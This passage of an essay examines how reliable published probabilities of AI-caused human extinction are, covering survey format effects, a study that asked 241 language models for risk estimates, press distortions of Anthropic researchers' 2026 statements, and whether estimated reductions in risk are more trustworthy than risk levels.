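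The disagreement is also useful information. Even unreliable survey answers are enough to show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. Grace notes that people often used to claim nobody did, which would have been reassuring if true. Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two people can both call a risk "significant" without noticing that one means 1% and the other 50%. Carlsmith prefers numbers to such phrases for this reason, though he wants readers to treat his own as very tentative.

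### From 2% to one in 30 million

All of this assumes that people's estimates reflect what they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on the public. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts in the institute's tournament. The institute then showed the same people a list of unlikely events and their probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer again as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

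The second answer isn't necessarily better. When the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left, perhaps meaning only that the risk is very small. The "1 in X" format also confuses some readers, who see that 700 is larger than 500 and conclude that 1 in 700 is the larger risk, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Since the institute changed the format and added examples at the same time, the test can't show how much each change mattered.

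Karger told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried this on experts or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have appeared since. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* can't substitute for one, because its Harvard audience differed from the AI researchers in much more than the answer format. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee guessed that the effect would be smaller for experts, because most had settled views, and for superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be huge. If the superforecasters' 0.38% fell by a factor of only a thousand, it would be about 1 in 260,000.

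Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% actually believe the risk is tiny. Someone who believes it is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them were confused in the same way. If thinking about other unlikely events made people lower their estimates, those who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines should give the lowest ones, but their estimates were similar to the others' or slightly higher. These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among researchers, but confirming it would still require running the test on them.

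Researchers can partly determine the right format by testing different ones on risks with known answers. Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, who first put the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting at below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure, which Karger said is about 1 in 50,000. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that errors go both ways because people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them.

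### 241 answers from similar sources

Averaging more answers helps only if they don't share the same mistakes. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers Grace and colleagues' question about extinction or disempowerment, repeating it five times at each available setting. The question doesn't specify a date or a level of safety effort.

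| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' answers look like a consensus, but Kauk doesn't treat them as independent judgments. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The developers also use similar methods to shape how models respond. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* models are worth only this many independent ones:

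*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, 241 models are worth about two.

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, but they may also have been trained on more of what worried people have written. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published ones out of the training data. Until someone runs this test, a politician who cites the 10% alongside the expert surveys may be counting the same opinions twice.

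### "More than 10% within the next decade"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

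Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes these two posts and a third by Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. The table compares them with other statements Axios reported that week.

| Speaker | Probability | Outcome | Date | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | "Could" | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Not stated |
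| Samuel Marks | "Could" | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "The next few years" | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Extinction | None | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Not stated |
| Paul Christiano | "I expect" | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | Once someone builds superintelligence | No "more robust alignment" |

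Only Hubinger gives a probability, an outcome and a date. Christiano is the only one who mentions safety effort, but his statement assumes that someone builds superintelligence, so it isn't a forecast that people will lose control.

The press soon changed the details. Axios opened its report by saying that the three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which fits Coxon's post but not Hubinger's. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly and then calls his figure a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the part that falls before the end of 2030 is:

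1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4%

Moving the date therefore more than doubles the risk. The true gap is probably larger, because Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, drops the "more than" and says that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post contains no such condition. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so he was most likely giving the risk with the safety effort he expects. To see how much the condition matters, suppose there is an even chance of proper safeguards, and the risk with them is 2%. If the risk without them is 10%, the overall risk is 6%. If the overall risk is 10%, the risk without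 them is 18%.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) includes a chart of Saeri and colleagues' business-as-usual estimates, with 21.5% at the top. In the Delphi study, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, but a reader could easily mistake the 21.5% for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030.

Critics mostly objected to giving a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that when the public hears "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title, it assumes the figure is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked making up a number when the details are hard to keep track of. Hinton made a similar point when he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Yet leaving out the number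 wouldn't have made the warning any clearer. Coxon and Marks gave no probability, and their "could" is consistent with any probability from one in a million to 90%. GDN Online more usefully pointed out that Hubinger didn't explain how AI would wipe out humanity. Without that explanation, nobody can tell which step to dispute or which safeguard might help.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers starts from the arguments instead in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute for mathematicians because he didn't know how worried to be. He specifies the outcome as extinction caused by AI, but says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He sorts the debate into layers, starting with the first objections that come to mind, then the usual replies, then the replies to those. In January 2025 his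 main objection was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us, and he now thinks his arguments then were little more than first-layer ones. This approach comes closer to the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, because a reader can check each reply.

Gowers mentions "a 30% chance that AI would kill us all within five years" as a hypothetical, asking whether he could face his grandson if he believed it and did nothing. Someone could easily quote the figure as his forecast.

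### Is a difference more reliable than a level?

Gowers bases his case for acting on how much action could reduce the risk. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since eight million is about a thousandth of the world's population. Whether such a reduction is plausible depends on how high the risk is to begin with. Mathematicians would have to remove a hundredth of a 10% risk, but more than a quarter of a 0.38% risk, which is much harder to believe.

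The difference between two estimates can still be more accurate than either estimate if the same error affects both. Suppose a safeguard would really lower a risk from 4% to 2%, and an expert makes one of three errors.

| Expert's error | Estimate without safeguard | Estimate with safeguard | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 2 | 50% |
| Doubles both estimates | 8% | 4% | 4 | 50% |
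| Adds 5 points to both | 9% | 7% | 2 | 22% |
| Doubles only the first | 8% | 2% | 6 | 75% |

If both estimates are wrong by the same factor, the relative fall is still correct. If both are too high or too low by the same number of percentage points, the fall in points is still correct. If only one estimate is wrong, both measures of the fall are wrong.

Some errors probably affect both estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that general pessimism or optimism influences all of a person's answers. A reluctance to enter very small numbers would also raise both estimates, but by roughly the same amount rather than the same factor, so safeguards would look less effective than they are.

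Other errors affect only one of the two estimates, such as the pressure on an expert who sees both scenarios to report a lower risk with more safety effort. Experts may also imagine different things when told to assume no safeguards. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate scientists have a fairly clear idea of a world without efforts to cut emissions, but that AI companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. "No safeguards" is therefore a poor baseline on its own. A question can instead state which safety work continues in both scenarios, so the reader went too far in concluding that estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is useless.

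Even if an estimate of the relative fall in risk is correct, a government also needs to know the starting risk to decide how much to spend. In a world of 8.2 billion people, halving a 2% risk of extinction saves 82 million lives on average, while halving a risk of 1 in 30 million saves about 140. The relative fall is enough to compare two safeguards against the same risk, but not to judge whether either is worth a billion dollars.

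The trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models is a small test of whether forecasters predict differences better than levels, and here they did not. The median forecast for novices without the models was about 5 points too high. The forecasts implied that the models would add 15 points, but the novices who had them did slightly worse than the others, so the predicted difference was off by more than 16 points.
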